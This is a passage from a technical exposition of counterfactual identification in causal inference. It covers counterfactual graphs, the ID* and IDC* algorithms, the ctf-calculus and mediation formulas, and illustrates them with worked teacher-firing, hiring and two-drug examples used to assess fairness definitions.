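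A does not merge with the constant "high", because A still has an equation and the constant does not. The arrow into the merged firing node could therefore come from either of them. Shpitser and Pearl allow an arbitrary choice, so the final graph is not unique, but every version is valid. *Identifying Counterfactual Queries with the R Package cfid* (Tikka, 2022), which presents the first R implementation of Shpitser and Pearl's algorithms, always leaves out the constant in such cases.

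The inconsistency check in step 4 detects queries whose events cannot all hold for the same person. If the events are A = high, Y = 1 and Y_high = 0, then Y and Y_high merge into one node that would have to be both 1 and 0. The probability is zero in every model, so no data are needed to establish it. Without merging, this query would look like other combinations of Y with a counterfactual Y, many of which no experiment can identify.

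Step 5 changes only labels. Step 6 deletes variables that are not in the query and do not affect anything in it. Such a variable always takes some value, so summing over all its values does not change the query's probability.

Shpitser and Pearl stress that the resulting graph is a causal graph of an ordinary model, except that some variables, such as Y and Y_low, have the same equation. D-separation and c-components therefore work on it as they do on any causal graph, and their identification algorithms, ID* and IDC*, rely on this.

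### Two questions about the teachers

For P(Y_low = 1 | A = high), the algorithm starts from the twin network. It merges C with C_low. It leaves A and the constant "low" apart, and it cannot merge Y with Y_low, because the class level is high for one and low for the other. The query contains only Y_low and A. The actual decision Y is not in the query and affects nothing in it, so step 6 deletes it. U_Y now affects only Y_low and no longer needs to appear. What remains is

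A ← C → Y_low ← low

The only path between A and Y_low goes through the fork at C, so they are independent given C. We can now see this without tracing paths through the twin network.

Now take the teachers who had high-level classes and kept their jobs. The query is P(Y_low = 1 | A = high, Y = 0), and the merges are the same, but Y is part of the query this time and has to stay. The graph is the previous one with three arrows added:

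C → Y, A → Y and Y ↔ Y_low

The two-headed arrow connects the actual decision to the counterfactual one, and no recorded variable lies between them to block the connection. Within an area and class level, a teacher keeping her job can therefore be evidence about what would have happened with a different class. The graph does not show the strength or direction of this evidence. The original firing system and the system with the 0.75 rule have the same graph, but the answer for high-income areas was 0.196 under the first and 0.268 under the second.

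Conditioning on Y also opens the path A → Y ↔ Y_low, because Y is a collider on it. Class level is then associated with Y_low even among teachers in the same area. In the original system, the 0.196 applies only to teachers who kept their jobs with high-level classes. A teacher in the same area who kept her job with a low-level class has zero chance of losing it with such a class.

Deleting Y from the earlier graph therefore lets an analyst derive the total directly. Keeping Y and summing over its two values would split the total into two parts that, as we have seen, the data cannot determine.

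### When nothing merges

Merging simplifies the graph most when the attribute affects few variables, as in the firing example. In a hiring example from Tikka, education (X) affects work experience (Z), both affect the hiring decision (Y), and education and work experience share an unobserved cause. The quantity of interest is the probability that applicants would be hired with education x, given that their actual education is x′ and that they would have work experience z if their education were x.

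The algorithm cannot merge any of the copies. Work experience depends on education, which differs between the two worlds, and the hiring decision depends on both. But it can still delete the actual work experience and the actual decision, because neither is in the query or affects anything in it. This leaves

x → Z_x → Y_x, x → Y_x and X ↔ Z_x

Even in this graph, an applicant's actual education X is independent of the counterfactual hiring decision Y_x given Z_x, the work experience they would have had with education x. Conditioning on Z_x blocks the path X ↔ Z_x → Y_x. It would normally open the path X ↔ Z_x ← x → Y_x, where Z_x is a collider, but that path also passes through x, which is a constant and so cannot transmit information.

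### A query with three worlds

Shpitser and Pearl demonstrate the whole algorithm on a medical question. A patient takes two drugs in doses X and D. Drug X affects a symptom Y through an intermediate variable W, and drug D affects it through an intermediate symptom Z. An unobserved cause influences both the dose of drug X and the symptom Y:

X → W → Y ← Z ← D and X ↔ Y

The patient took dose x′ of drug X and dose d of drug D, and we know that Z would be z if the dose of D were set to d. We want the probability of symptom Y if the dose of X had been x, which is P(Y_x = y | X = x′, Z_d = z, D = d). This query involves the actual world, the world under do(X = x) and the world under do(D = d), so the parallel-worlds graph has three copies of five variables, or 15 nodes, not counting the background variables.

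The algorithm works through the variables from the doses to the symptom:

| Variable | Copies that merge | Copy that stays separate | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X and X_d | the constant x | X and X_d have the same equation and background variable; x has no equation |
| D | D and D_x | the constant d | as for X |
| W | W and W_d | W_x | the dose of drug X is x′ for W and W_d but x for W_x |
| Z | Z, Z_x and Z_d | none | the dose of drug D is d in all three worlds |
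| Y | Y and Y_d | Y_x | Y_x depends on W_x, the others on W |

Whether Z_d merges with the other two copies of Z depends on the evidence. Z and Z_x depend on D, the dose the patient actually took, while Z_d depends on the constant d. The evidence in this query includes D = d, so all three copies depend on the same dose. If the observed dose were different from d, Z_d would stay separate from Z, with a two-headed arrow between them. A counterfactual graph may therefore change when the values in the query change.

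Z_d has now become Z, so the query is P(Y_x = y | X = x′, Z = z, D = d). W, Y and the constant d are not in it and no longer affect anything in it. Deleting them leaves six of the 15 nodes:

x → W_x → Y_x ← Z ← D and X ↔ Y_x

The reduction also corrects a misleading result of d-separation. In the parallel-worlds graph, the path D_x → Z_x → Y_x stays open when we condition on Z, because Z and Z_x are different nodes, so the dose of drug D still appears to be informative about Y_x after we learn Z. In the reduced graph, the path is D → Z → Y_x, and conditioning on Z blocks it.

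### Single-world intervention graphs

In 2013 Thomas Richardson and James Robins proposed a simpler graph that needs no copying or merging. Their single-world intervention graph for do(A = low) splits the node for class level in two. One half is the class level the teacher actually had, which keeps the incoming arrow from C. The other half is the constant "low", which takes over the outgoing arrow to firing. Every variable that class level affects gets the subscript "low". The result is A ← C → Y_low ← low, the same graph that make-cg produced for the teachers with high-level classes.

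Correa and Bareinboim observe that a single-world graph amounts to a twin network that takes the variables the intervention affects from the altered world and all other variables from the actual one. It therefore contains only one version of each affected variable. The question about the teacher who kept her job requires both Y and Y_low, so this graph cannot represent it.

The same limit applies to mediators. Suppose class level affects firing only through the credited improvement in test scores, A → M → Y, with no confounding. Among teachers with the same actual improvement M, A is still informative about Y_low, because two teachers who achieved the same improvement with different kinds of class probably differ in skill, and skill would also affect the improvement with a low-level class. The single-world graph cannot represent this dependence because it contains M_low but not M.

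This restriction helps by keeping the analyst closer to what an experiment could check. Counterfactual randomisation of classes could test whether A and Y_low are independent given C, but no experiment could test a claim about Y and Y_low together. Yang and Bareinboim rank several kinds of graph by the constraints they encode and describe a trade-off between expressive power and empirical falsifiability. They also define two new kinds of graph limited to constraints that experiments can test.

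### Ancestral multi-world networks

Make-cg has a drawback for testing whether two counterfactual variables are independent for all their values. Each combination of values may give a different graph, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. Twenty yes-or-no variables have more than a million combinations. Richardson and Robins wrote in 2013 that nobody knew an algorithm that solved the general problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the graph.

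Correa and Bareinboim solved this problem with the ancestral multi-world network, which they published in 2025. Instead of building every world and then removing most of it, their method adds only the nodes that matter:

1. Remove from each subscript any intervention that cannot affect the variable. C_low becomes C, for instance, because class level does not affect the area.
2. Add each variable in the question and its ancestors in its own world, with the arrows between them, and remove ineffective interventions from their subscripts too. Constants are left out.
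3. If a variable appears in more than one version, add a background variable with arrows to all of them.
4. If the causal graph has a two-headed arrow between two variables that are both present, add a background variable with arrows to every version of both.

One of their examples fits a variant of the firing system in which class level affects firing only through the credited improvement M, and area affects both class level and firing:

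C → A → M → Y and C → Y

We want to know whether a teacher's actual class level A is informative about two counterfactual variables once we know her area. One is Y_{low, m}, the decision with a low-level class and an improvement of m. The other is M_high, the improvement with a high-level class. A parallel-worlds graph would need three copies of four variables, or 12 nodes, plus the shared background variables.

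In the new method, Y_{low, m} becomes Y_m, because class level can affect firing only through the improvement, which the intervention has already fixed. The ancestors of Y_m are Y_m itself and C. M_high has no ancestors except itself, since the only arrow into M comes from class level, which is constant in that world. A adds only C, which is already included. The resulting network has four nodes, with A ← C → Y_m connected and M_high separate. No variable appears twice, so the network needs no background variables. By d-separation, A is not informative about either Y_m or M_high.

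For the teacher who kept her job, the method adds Y_low, Y, A and C. Y_low and Y are both versions of the firing variable, so the method also adds U_Y, with an arrow to each. The resulting graph is the same as the one make-cg produced, except that it lacks the constant.

In the medical query, the new network keeps Z and Z_d as separate nodes because it does not use the fact that the patient took dose d. The analyst has to apply the consistency rule separately to replace Z_d with Z. Make-cg applies the rule while building the graph, but its graph is then valid only for patients who match the evidence.

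Correa and Bareinboim prove that d-separation is sound and complete for their network. It is sound because variables it separates are independent in every model with the given causal graph, and complete because variables it does not separate are dependent in at least one such model. To prove completeness, they take an open path and construct a model in which each variable on it is 1 if an odd number of its causes on the path are 1, and 0 otherwise. Information then passes along the whole path, so the variables at its ends are dependent. They add a little random noise so that every combination of values has a positive probability.

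They compare the methods as follows, where n is the number of variables, m the number of arrows, z the number of different interventions and d the largest number of values that any variable can take:

| Graph | Covers any combination of worlds in the graph? | D-separation complete? | Time to test an independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin network | yes, for two worlds | no | proportional to n + m |
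| Single-world intervention graph | no | yes, for the variables it contains | proportional to n + m |
| Counterfactual graphs from make-cg | yes | conjectured | proportional to dⁿ(n + m) |
| Parallel-worlds graph with equal copies merged | yes | yes | proportional to zn(n + m) |
| Ancestral multi-world network | yes | yes | proportional to z(n + m) |

With three interventions and 20 variables, n + m is multiplied by 3 for the ancestral network, by 60 for the merged parallel-worlds graph, and by more than a million for counterfactual graphs if the variables are binary. The last figure is for testing independence across all values of the variables. An auditor with one query, such as the chance that a teacher who kept her job with a high-level class would have lost it with a low-level one, already knows the values in the evidence and can start from a single counterfactual graph.

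## Deciding identifiability from the counterfactual graph

A counterfactual graph is the causal graph of a single model, so the joint probability of its variables is a product with one factor for each c-component (a group of variables linked by chains of two-headed arrows). Each factor is the probability of that component's variables when an intervention fixes all the other variables.

In the firing example every variable is a component of its own, and the product is

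P(c, a, y) = P(c) × P(a | do(c)) × P(y | do(a, c))

The formula omits interventions on a variable's effects because they do not change the variable. If an unrecorded cause affected both class level and firing, the last two factors would become the single factor P(a, y | do(c)).

Each factor is the result of one experiment. Variables in different components share no unobserved cause, so an analyst can study them in separate experiments and multiply the results. But the analyst has to observe all the variables within a component in the same experiment. This may be impossible in a counterfactual graph, because a component can contain variables from two worlds with conflicting interventions.

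### The ID* algorithm

Shpitser and Pearl built an algorithm called ID* on this idea. Its input is a causal graph and a list of counterfactual events. It either fails or returns a formula for the probability that all the events happen, written in terms of the experimental distributions P*. It has nine lines:

1. If the list is empty, return 1.
2. If an event contradicts its own intervention, such as A = high under do(A = low), return 0.
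3. If an event merely repeats its own intervention, such as A = low under do(A = low), delete it and start again with the rest.
4. Build the counterfactual graph with make-cg and rename the events to match.
5. If make-cg reports an inconsistency, return 0.
6. If the graph has more than one c-component, treat each as a separate problem. Its events are the values of the component's own variables, under an intervention that sets all the other variables to their values. Run ID* on each problem, multiply the answers, and sum over the values of any variable that is not in the query.
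7. If there is only one c-component, go on to line 8.
8. If an intervention sets a variable to one value, while another intervention or an observation gives it a different value, fail.
9. Otherwise, combine all the interventions into one and return the probability of the component's variables under it.

Constants such as "low" do not belong to any component.

Line 9 is valid because adding an intervention that does not affect a variable leaves the variable unchanged. If no two interventions conflict, we can therefore apply all of them to every variable in the component. The variables then belong to the same world, which a single experiment can produce.

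### Turning evidence into an intervention

Most questions about discrimination are conditional, because they concern people with a particular record. For these, Shpitser and Pearl provide a second algorithm, IDC*:

1. Run ID* on the evidence alone. If its probability is zero, the question is undefined.
2. Build the counterfactual graph for the query and the evidence together.
3. If they are inconsistent, return 0.
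4. Look for a piece of evidence that is linked to the query variables only through its own effects. To test this, delete the arrows that leave it and check whether d-separation then holds. If it does, turn the observation into an intervention on the query variables it affects, and start again.
5. When no more evidence can be moved, run ID* on everything that is left and divide by the probability of the remaining evidence.

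The check in line 1 is necessary because evidence from several worlds can be impossible even when every combination of recorded values occurs in the data.

Line 4 relies on the fact that observing a value and setting it have the same consequences when no back-door path is open. Take the hiring example from Tikka, which asks how likely applicants with education x′ would be to be hired if they had education x, given that they would then have experience z. Its counterfactual graph was

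x → Z_x → Y_x, x → Y_x and X ↔ Z_x

If we delete the arrow from Z_x to Y_x, the only remaining path between them runs through the constant x, which transmits no association. We can therefore replace the observation Z_x = z with an intervention, which turns Y_x into Y_{x,z}. The applicants' actual education is now unconnected to the decision, so we can drop it from the condition too. This leaves P(Y = 1 | do(x, z)), which on this graph equals the hiring rate among applicants who actually have education x and experience z.

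ID* would fail on the evidence in this example because education is observed at x′ and set to x within one component. IDC* succeeds because it stops at line 1 only if the evidence has probability zero, and line 4 then removes the part that causes this conflict.

### The two questions about the teachers

The first question asks how often teachers with high-level classes would lose their jobs if they had low-level ones. The graph is A ← C → Y_low ← low. IDC* cannot turn the actual class level into an intervention because of the open path through the area, so it passes both events to ID*. The components are {A}, {C} and {Y_low}, and line 6 gives

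P(Y_low = 1, A = high) = Σ_c P(Y = 1 | do(low, c)) × P(A = high | do(c)) × P(c)

A program that followed line 6 literally would attach two class levels to the firing variable, the "low" it already has and the "high" from A. Line 8 would then report a conflict, which is spurious because the teacher's actual class level does not affect Y_low in this graph. Tikka points out that one has to delete such redundant interventions before line 8, and that Shpitser and Pearl do so in a worked example although their algorithm does not include the step.

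The model has no hidden confounding, so each intervention can be replaced by conditioning. The sum is then 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.101. Dividing by P(A = high), which is 0.5, gives

P(Y_low = 1 | A = high) = Σ_c P(Y = 1 | low, c) × P(c | high) = 0.202

This is the weighting by area from before, but now the algorithm has derived it from the graph.

The second question concerns the teachers who had high-level classes and kept their jobs. The graph gains the actual decision Y, with arrows from C and A, and the link Y ↔ Y_low. Neither piece of evidence can become an intervention, so ID* receives the events Y_low = 1, A = high and Y = 0. The components are {A}, {C} and {Y, Y_low}, and the factor for the last of these is

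P(Y_{high, c} = 0, Y_{low, c} = 1)

Both variables depend on the same U_Y, but one has a high class level and the other a low one. The algorithm detects this conflict at line 8 and fails.

Identification fails because of one factor, the share of teachers in an area who would lose their jobs only with a low-level class. In high-income areas this share is 0.1825 in the original firing system and 0.25 in the one with the 0.75 rule. The records supply the rest of the formula, including the probability of the evidence, as *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes for a query of the same form. Because the share differs, the answer for the whole district is 73 out of 471 teachers (0.155) in the original system and 100 out of 471 (0.212) in the one with the 0.75 rule.

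### The criterion for failure

Shpitser and Pearl condense the algorithm into a criterion that one can check on the counterfactual graph. The probability of a list of events is unidentifiable from P* if and only if some c-component has a direct cause that is set to one value, while one of these also holds:

- the same cause has a different value for another variable in the component;
- the component contains the cause itself, observed at a different value.

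The teacher who kept her job is an example of the first case. For a conditional query, the criterion applies to the query that remains after IDC* has turned as much of the evidence as it can into interventions.

The smallest graph that fails has a single arrow in the original model, A → Y. If we ask about the decision under both class levels, the counterfactual graph is

low → Y_low ↔ Y_high ← high

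This graph is called the w-graph, and it looks like a W when the shared background variable is drawn in the middle. Identification fails because the shares of the four types of teacher in an area add up to 1, which leaves three unknowns, and experiments supply only two numbers, the firing rates for low-level and high-level classes. *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) uses the same kind of argument for a model with one cause and one effect, where the data provide too few constraints to determine the distribution of the hidden variable.

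The conflict can also involve two different variables. The college that screened applicants wanted to combine the admission decision for one race with the scholarship decision for another. Both decisions depended on the same hidden coin, so a single component again had a cause with two values. Shpitser and Pearl call these zig-zag graphs. The chain of two-headed arrows may pass through any number of other variables.

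To prove that a counterfactual with a zig-zag graph is not identifiable, Shpitser and Pearl compare two models. In the first, each variable is 1 if an odd number of its causes are 1, and 0 otherwise. The second is the same except that the two decisions ignore the attribute. In any one experiment, changing the attribute in the first model flips both decisions, so whether the total is odd or even stays the same. The experiments therefore give the same results in both models, but combining decisions made under different attribute values reveals the difference.

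### What completeness means

ID* and IDC* are complete, so if either fails, no other method can compute the counterfactual quantity from the same graph and experiments.

The proof traces every failure back to a w-graph or a zig-zag graph through steps that never make a query easier to identify. One such step adds an effect of variables already in the graph. If a query about the causes cannot be identified from experiments, neither can the corresponding query about an effect that may depend on those causes in any way. Another step merges two variables into one, which describes the same system in less detail and so cannot make the query easier to identify.

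Attributes with only two values are an exception. Suppose nobody recorded the area, so the causal graph is A → Y and A ↔ Y. For the first question about the teachers, the counterfactual graph is then A ↔ Y_low ← low. Class level is observed at high and set to low within one component. This is the second case of the criterion, so ID* fails. The earlier subtraction still gives 0.202 if the district has randomised classes and kept its records.

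The two results are compatible because the algorithm uses only the graph, which does not specify how many values a variable has. For this pattern, the counterexample in the proof merges variables, which gives the attribute more than two values. An auditor with a two-valued attribute should therefore try the subtraction before accepting this kind of failure.

### Finishing the question about the two drugs

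The medical question with three worlds shows that a variable can have two values without causing a failure. It asked how likely symptom Y would have been with dose x of drug X, for a patient who took dose x′ and had the intermediate symptom z. The reduced graph was

x → W_x → Y_x ← Z ← D and X ↔ Y_x

IDC* first looks at Z. Without its arrow to Y_x, nothing links it to Y_x, so Z = z becomes an intervention. The dose of drug D affected Y_x only through Z, so it drops out. The actual dose of drug X has to stay because of the two-headed arrow. ID* then receives Y_{x,z} = y and X = x′, and splits the graph into {X, Y_{x,z}} and {W_x}. The result is

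P(Y_x = y | X = x′, Z_d = z, D = d) = [Σ_w P(y, x′ | do(z, w)) × P(w | do(x))] / P(x′)

The dose of drug X is x′ in one factor and x in the other, but the two factors come from separate experiments. Once an intervention fixes W, the hypothetical dose x no longer affects Y.

Tikka shows that the query is not identifiable if drug X also affects the symptom directly. The hypothetical dose x then has an arrow to Y_x, which is in the same component as the actual dose x′, and fixing W no longer makes x irrelevant.

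### From experiments to records

The formulas so far may contain terms that depend on experiments nobody has carried out. In a second stage, the analyst tries to rewrite each of these terms using observational data alone, with Shpitser and Pearl's ID algorithm for the effects of interventions. ID also splits the graph by c-component, but it handles only one world at a time.

For the version of the firing system in which class level works through the credited improvement M, and the neighbourhood is unrecorded, the graph is

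A → M → Y and A ↔ Y

To find P(y | do(a)), ID proceeds as follows:

1. It removes A from the graph. M and Y are now separate components, so the answer is Σ_m P(m | do(a)) × P(y | do(a, m)).
2. No two-headed arrow links A to M, so observing A is as good as setting it, and the first factor is P(m | a).
3. For the second factor, it goes back to the component that contains Y in the full graph, {A, Y}. The factor for this component is P(a′) × P(y | a′, m), which the records supply.
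4. With M fixed, A has no effect on Y, so the algorithm sums over the values of A and gets Σ_a′ P(y | a′, m) × P(a′).

The product is the front-door formula. If class level also affected firing directly, step 4 would be impossible, because A would still affect Y after M was fixed. A and Y would be left in one component, and the algorithm could not separate the effect of class level from the influence of the neighbourhood.

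Shpitser and Pearl call the structure that makes ID fail a hedge. It consists of two c-components, one inside the other, that lead to the same final variables. The intervention acts on some variables in the larger c-component but none in the smaller. For the effect of A on Y in the graph A → Y, A ↔ Y, the two c-components are {A, Y} and {Y}. ID is also complete, so an effect is unidentifiable from observational data exactly when the graph contains a hedge for it or for part of it.

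In the medical example the second stage succeeds. The effect of the dose on W has no confounding, so P(w | do(x)) is P(w | x). Conditioning on the actual dose blocks the path from W back through X to Y, and the whole answer becomes

Σ_w P(y | x′, z, w) × P(w | x)

The first factor comes from patients who took dose x′ and the second from patients who took dose x.

A district may have its records and data from some, but not all, possible experiments. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (Correa, Lee and Bareinboim, 2021) gives a complete algorithm for any such combination of data. The algorithm first rewrites a query so that the intervention on each variable fixes all its direct causes. P(Y_{high, c} = 0, Y_{low, c} = 1), the factor on which ID* failed, already has this form. The algorithm then tries to obtain each factor from the available data.

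### Verdicts on the fairness definitions

The table applies the criterion to the definitions without nested counterfactuals, for graphs where the attribute affects the decision. "Records" means observational data on all the variables in the graph.

| Definition | Counterfactual term | Without hidden confounding | With hidden confounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | P(Y_a′ = 1) | identifiable from records | always identifiable from experiments, sometimes from records |
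| Effect on one group | P(Y_a′ = 1 \| A = a) | identifiable from records | may fail even with all experiments |
| Counterfactual spurious effect | P(Y_a = 1 \| A = a′) | identifiable from records | may fail even with all experiments |
| Counterfactual fairness, if the attribute affects nothing in the record | P(Y_a′ = 1 \| X = x, A = a) | identifiable from records | may fail even with all experiments |
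| Counterfactual fairness, if the record contains a mediator | P(Y_a′ = 1 \| X = x, A = a) | fails | fails |
| Probability of necessity | P(Y_a′ = 0 \| A = a, Y = 1) | fails | fails |
| Same decision for each person under both values | P(Y_a = 1, Y_a′ = 0) | fails | fails |

Identification of the effect on one group fails when a chain of two-headed arrows connects the attribute to a variable that it directly affects on the way to the decision. Identification of the next two definitions in the table can fail in the same way. In all three cases, the subtraction can still help if the attribute has two values and an experiment has randomly assigned it.

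If a query is not identifiable in a graph without hidden confounding, adding hidden confounding cannot make it identifiable. An extra two-headed arrow allows a shared hidden cause but does not require one, so the two models used to prove that the query is not identifiable still fit the new graph.

### Counterfactual fairness with a mediator in the record

The failure of counterfactual fairness matters most in practice, because real personnel files are full of things that a protected attribute may have influenced. It occurs even in a very simple Markovian model. Suppose class level affects the credited improvement in test scores, and the improvement alone determines firing:

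A → X → Y

For a teacher with a high-level class and improvement x, counterfactual fairness requires P(Y_low = 1 | X = x, A = high). The counterfactual graph is

A → X ↔ X_low → Y_low, with low → X_low

X and X_low are two versions of the same teacher's improvement and share a background variable, but one has a high-level class and the other a low-level class. This forms the w-graph again, one step before the decision.

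A version of the earlier coin example shows how much this leaves undetermined. Half of all classes improve well and half poorly, whatever their starting level, and the district fires every teacher whose class improves poorly. In one model, half the teachers get good results with any class and the other half with none. In another, half get good results only with strong classes and the other half only with weak ones. No experiment on classes or improvement can distinguish these models.

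Suppose a teacher had a high-level class, saw poor improvement and lost her job. In the first model, she would also have lost it with a low-level class, so the system is counterfactually fair to her. In the second model, she would certainly have kept it with a low-level class, so the system violates counterfactual fairness as badly as possible. Even knowing the exact firing rule, the auditor can't tell which verdict is right, because the uncertainty is about how teachers respond to their classes.

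If the auditor leaves the improvement out of the evidence, the question can be answered. In both models, teachers with high-level classes would lose their jobs half the time if they taught low-level classes instead.

### The counterfactual calculus

An analyst can also derive a formula by hand, with a set of rules that Correa and Bareinboim published in 2025 as the counterfactual calculus, or ctf-calculus. It extends Pearl's do-calculus, three rules for rewriting the effects of interventions, to expressions that involve several worlds. Its own three rules are:

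- **Consistency.** If a variable has the value x in some world, adding the intervention do(x) to the other variables of that world changes nothing, and neither does removing it.
- **Independence.** A piece of evidence can be added or removed if d-separation in the ancestral multi-world network shows that it is independent of the outcome, given the rest of the evidence.
- **Exclusion.** An intervention can be added or removed if it has no causal path to the variable in question, once the other interventions are in place.

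Consistency holds on any graph, while the other two depend on which arrows are missing. Correa and Bareinboim's first example is a derivation on a graph with the same shape as the teachers'. With the teachers' variables, the analyst begins by splitting the query by area, using ordinary probability:

P(Y_low = 1 | high) = Σ_c P(Y_low = 1 | C = c, A = high) × P(c | high)

The second factor is already observational. The first one changes as follows:

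| Step | First factor | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P(Y_low = 1 \| C_low = c, A = high) | exclusion: class level does not affect the area |
| 2 | P(Y_{low, c} = 1 \| C_low = c, A = high) | consistency: the area is c in the world with low-level classes |
| 3 | P(Y_{low, c} = 1 \| C = c, A = high) | exclusion again |
| 4 | P(Y_{low, c} = 1 \| C = c, A = low) | independence: given the area, the actual class level is uninformative |
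| 5 | P(Y = 1 \| C = c, A = low) | consistency: these teachers really have area c and a low-level class |

Steps 1 to 3 must go through C_low because consistency applies only within one world. Step 4 replaces teachers who have high-level classes with teachers who have low-level ones, which requires the substantive assumption that no unrecorded cause affects both class level and firing.

Correa and Bareinboim prove that the calculus, which includes the do-calculus as a special case, is complete. If a counterfactual is identifiable from a given combination of observational and experimental data, one can derive it from those data using these rules and the ordinary rules of probability.

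Knowing that the rules are complete does not help the analyst choose which one to apply next, and failing to find a derivation does not prove that none exists. Shpitser and Pearl had made a similar complaint about Joseph Halpern's complete proof system for counterfactuals, published in 2000, which lacked a method for finding proofs in a reasonable time. Showing that a counterfactual quantity is not identifiable requires an algorithm that is certain to stop, such as ID*.

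### Software

Tikka's R package cfid runs ID* and IDC*. The user types the causal graph as text, with `<->` for a two-headed arrow. The firing example is `C -> A -> Y; C -> Y`. The user also lists the events in the query and the evidence. The package reports whether the query is identifiable and, if so, prints the formula.

A setting determines which data the formula can use. By default, the package stops at experimental terms, so for the hiring example it returns the probability of being hired under do(x, z). If the user allows only observational data, it continues with ID and returns P(y | x, z). The package works symbolically and does no estimation, so the user would still have to insert the firing rates to get 0.202 in the teacher example.

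FairMind, a tool that Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) present in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, instead estimates the effects and assumes that they are identifiable. The user sorts the variables into four groups: the protected attribute, the outcome, confounders and mediators. The tool then applies the standard fairness model of Plečko and Bareinboim, which allows an unrecorded common cause of the attribute and the confounders but otherwise rules out hidden confounding between the groups. Under these assumptions, the records determine the total, direct, indirect and spurious effects. Berarducci and colleagues prove the formulas for these effects partly with the ctf-calculus.

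A large language model then writes a report from the computed numbers. For comparison, Berarducci and colleagues gave a language model the raw data on 395 students and asked it to do the whole analysis. The model miscalculated the total effect of gender on passing an exam and drew a wrong conclusion about the role of study time. It also used 15,150 tokens, the units of text that such models process, compared with 5,673 when FairMind did the calculations. One small dataset is weak evidence about language models in general, but separating the calculations from the writing also means that the language model never needs access to anyone's personal record.

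FairMind's results depend heavily on which variables the user classifies as confounders and which as mediators. Berarducci and colleagues analyse US census data on whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. In one analysis, education is a confounder and weekly working hours are a mediator. Women are about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and a direct effect of gender accounts for about 16 of these points. In a second analysis, the confounders are household relationship and native country, and the mediators are working hours and occupation. The gap is now 17 points, and gender causes only half a point of it.

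The size of the gap should not depend on the other variables, so the change from 19 to 17 points probably comes from the tool's smoothing of sparse data. The causal effects differ because the second analysis assumes that gender does not affect household relationship. If gender does influence whether and how people form households, household relationship is a mediator, and part of the "spurious" 97 percent of the gap is an indirect effect of gender.

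## Identifying direct, indirect and path-specific effects

The direct and indirect effects that FairMind computes are nested counterfactuals, in which the mediator takes the value it would have had under a different intervention. That value varies from person to person, but ID* accepts only interventions that set a variable to a constant. The analyst therefore has to rewrite the effects before checking whether the data determine them.

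### Why separating paths requires nesting

In 1996 a US appeals court said that the central question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same". Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, translate this test into a formula. For a female applicant, the formula is Y_{man, M_woman}, the decision she would receive if the employer treated her as a man but her qualifications M stayed as they are for her as a woman.

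No intervention that sets variables to constants has this meaning. Setting her sex to male would change her qualifications too, and setting qualifications to a fixed value m, as the controlled direct effect does, would give every applicant the same ones. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) point out in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* that holding variables fixed also has no counterpart for indirect effects, because it is unclear at what values to hold the other variables.

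Nested counterfactuals are easier to picture when a cause has separable parts. Nabi and Shpitser give the example of smoking, which exposes people to smoke and nicotine. If smoke causes lung cancer and nicotine affects health in other ways, a nicotine patch can separate these effects by giving someone a smoker's exposure to nicotine and a non-smoker's exposure to smoke. Similarly, changing the name on a CV can change the sex an employer perceives without changing the rest of the CV.

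### The unnesting theorem

The rewriting step is a short formula that Correa and colleagues call the counterfactual unnesting theorem:

P(Y_{a′, M_a} = y) = Σ_m P(Y_{a′, m} = y, M_a = m)

We can derive the formula by grouping people by M_a, the value their mediator would have under a. Each person belongs to exactly one group. In the group with M_a = m, setting the mediator to M_a is the same as setting it to m, so the nested variable Y_{a′, M_a} equals Y_{a′, m}. Adding up the groups gives the formula.

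The theorem holds in every structural causal model, with or without hidden confounding. If one nested counterfactual contains another, the analyst applies the theorem repeatedly, removing one level each time. A 2024 revision of the paper adds that, if the mediator affects the decision, the nested quantity is identifiable only if every term in the sum is, so unidentifiable terms cannot cancel out.

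Each term is an ordinary joint counterfactual, but it still combines two worlds because the decision is from the world with a′ and the mediator is from the world with a.

### The mediation formula

In the simplest graph with both kinds of effect, A affects M, and both affect Y:

A → M → Y and A → Y

If no two of these variables share an unobserved cause, the nested counterfactual reduces to observed rates in three steps:

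| Step | Expression | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Σ_m P(Y_{a′, m} = y, M_a = m) | unnesting |
| 2 | Σ_m P(Y_{a′, m} = y) × P(M_a = m) | M and Y share no unobserved cause |
| 3 | Σ_m P(y \| a′, m) × P(m \| a) | A shares no unobserved cause with M or Y |

The last line is the core of Pearl's mediation formula. Subtracting P(Y_a = y) from it gives the natural direct effect. If a recorded variable C confounds these relationships, the analyst applies the formula within each value of C and averages the results, weighting by P(c), as with the two areas in the teacher example. This works only if the attribute does not affect C.

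Step 2 assumes that Y_{a′, m} is independent of M_a. For a female applicant, this means that the decision she would receive as a man with qualifications m is independent of the qualifications she would have as a woman. Shpitser (2012), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding*, calls the assumption untestable because the two variables belong to worlds with different attribute values. The assumption follows from a structural causal model in which M and Y have independent background variables, so an analyst who omits M ↔ Y from the graph has already accepted it.

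How much an unobserved cause interferes with identification depends on which variables it connects. The table applies the conflict test for c-components to the direct effect in the whole population and among people who actually have attribute a. In each row, only the named pair shares an unobserved cause.

| Variables with a shared unobserved cause | Natural direct effect | Counterfactual direct effect on group a |
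|---|---|---|
| attribute and mediator | requires an experiment on the attribute | identifiable from records |
| attribute and decision | requires an experiment on the attribute | fails on the graph alone, even with all experiments |
| mediator and decision | fails even with all experiments | fails even with all experiments |

The first row may seem surprising, because conditioning on a group usually makes a quantity harder to identify. Suppose family background affects both A and M. For the whole population, the analyst needs P(M_a = m), which the hidden cause distorts. For people who have attribute a, M_a is simply the mediator value in their file, so the records are enough. The indirect effect on the same group does not have this advantage, because it requires M_a′ for people whose attribute is a. (In that case, and in the second row, the earlier subtraction may still help if the attribute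 has two values and suitable experiments are available.)

In the last row, the terms P(Y_{a′, m} = y, M_a = m) no longer split into two factors. One c-component contains a variable with the attribute set to a′ and another with it set to a, and this conflict makes ID* fail. Unrecorded talent that helps people both gain qualifications and do well in interviews would have this effect.

### A hiring example

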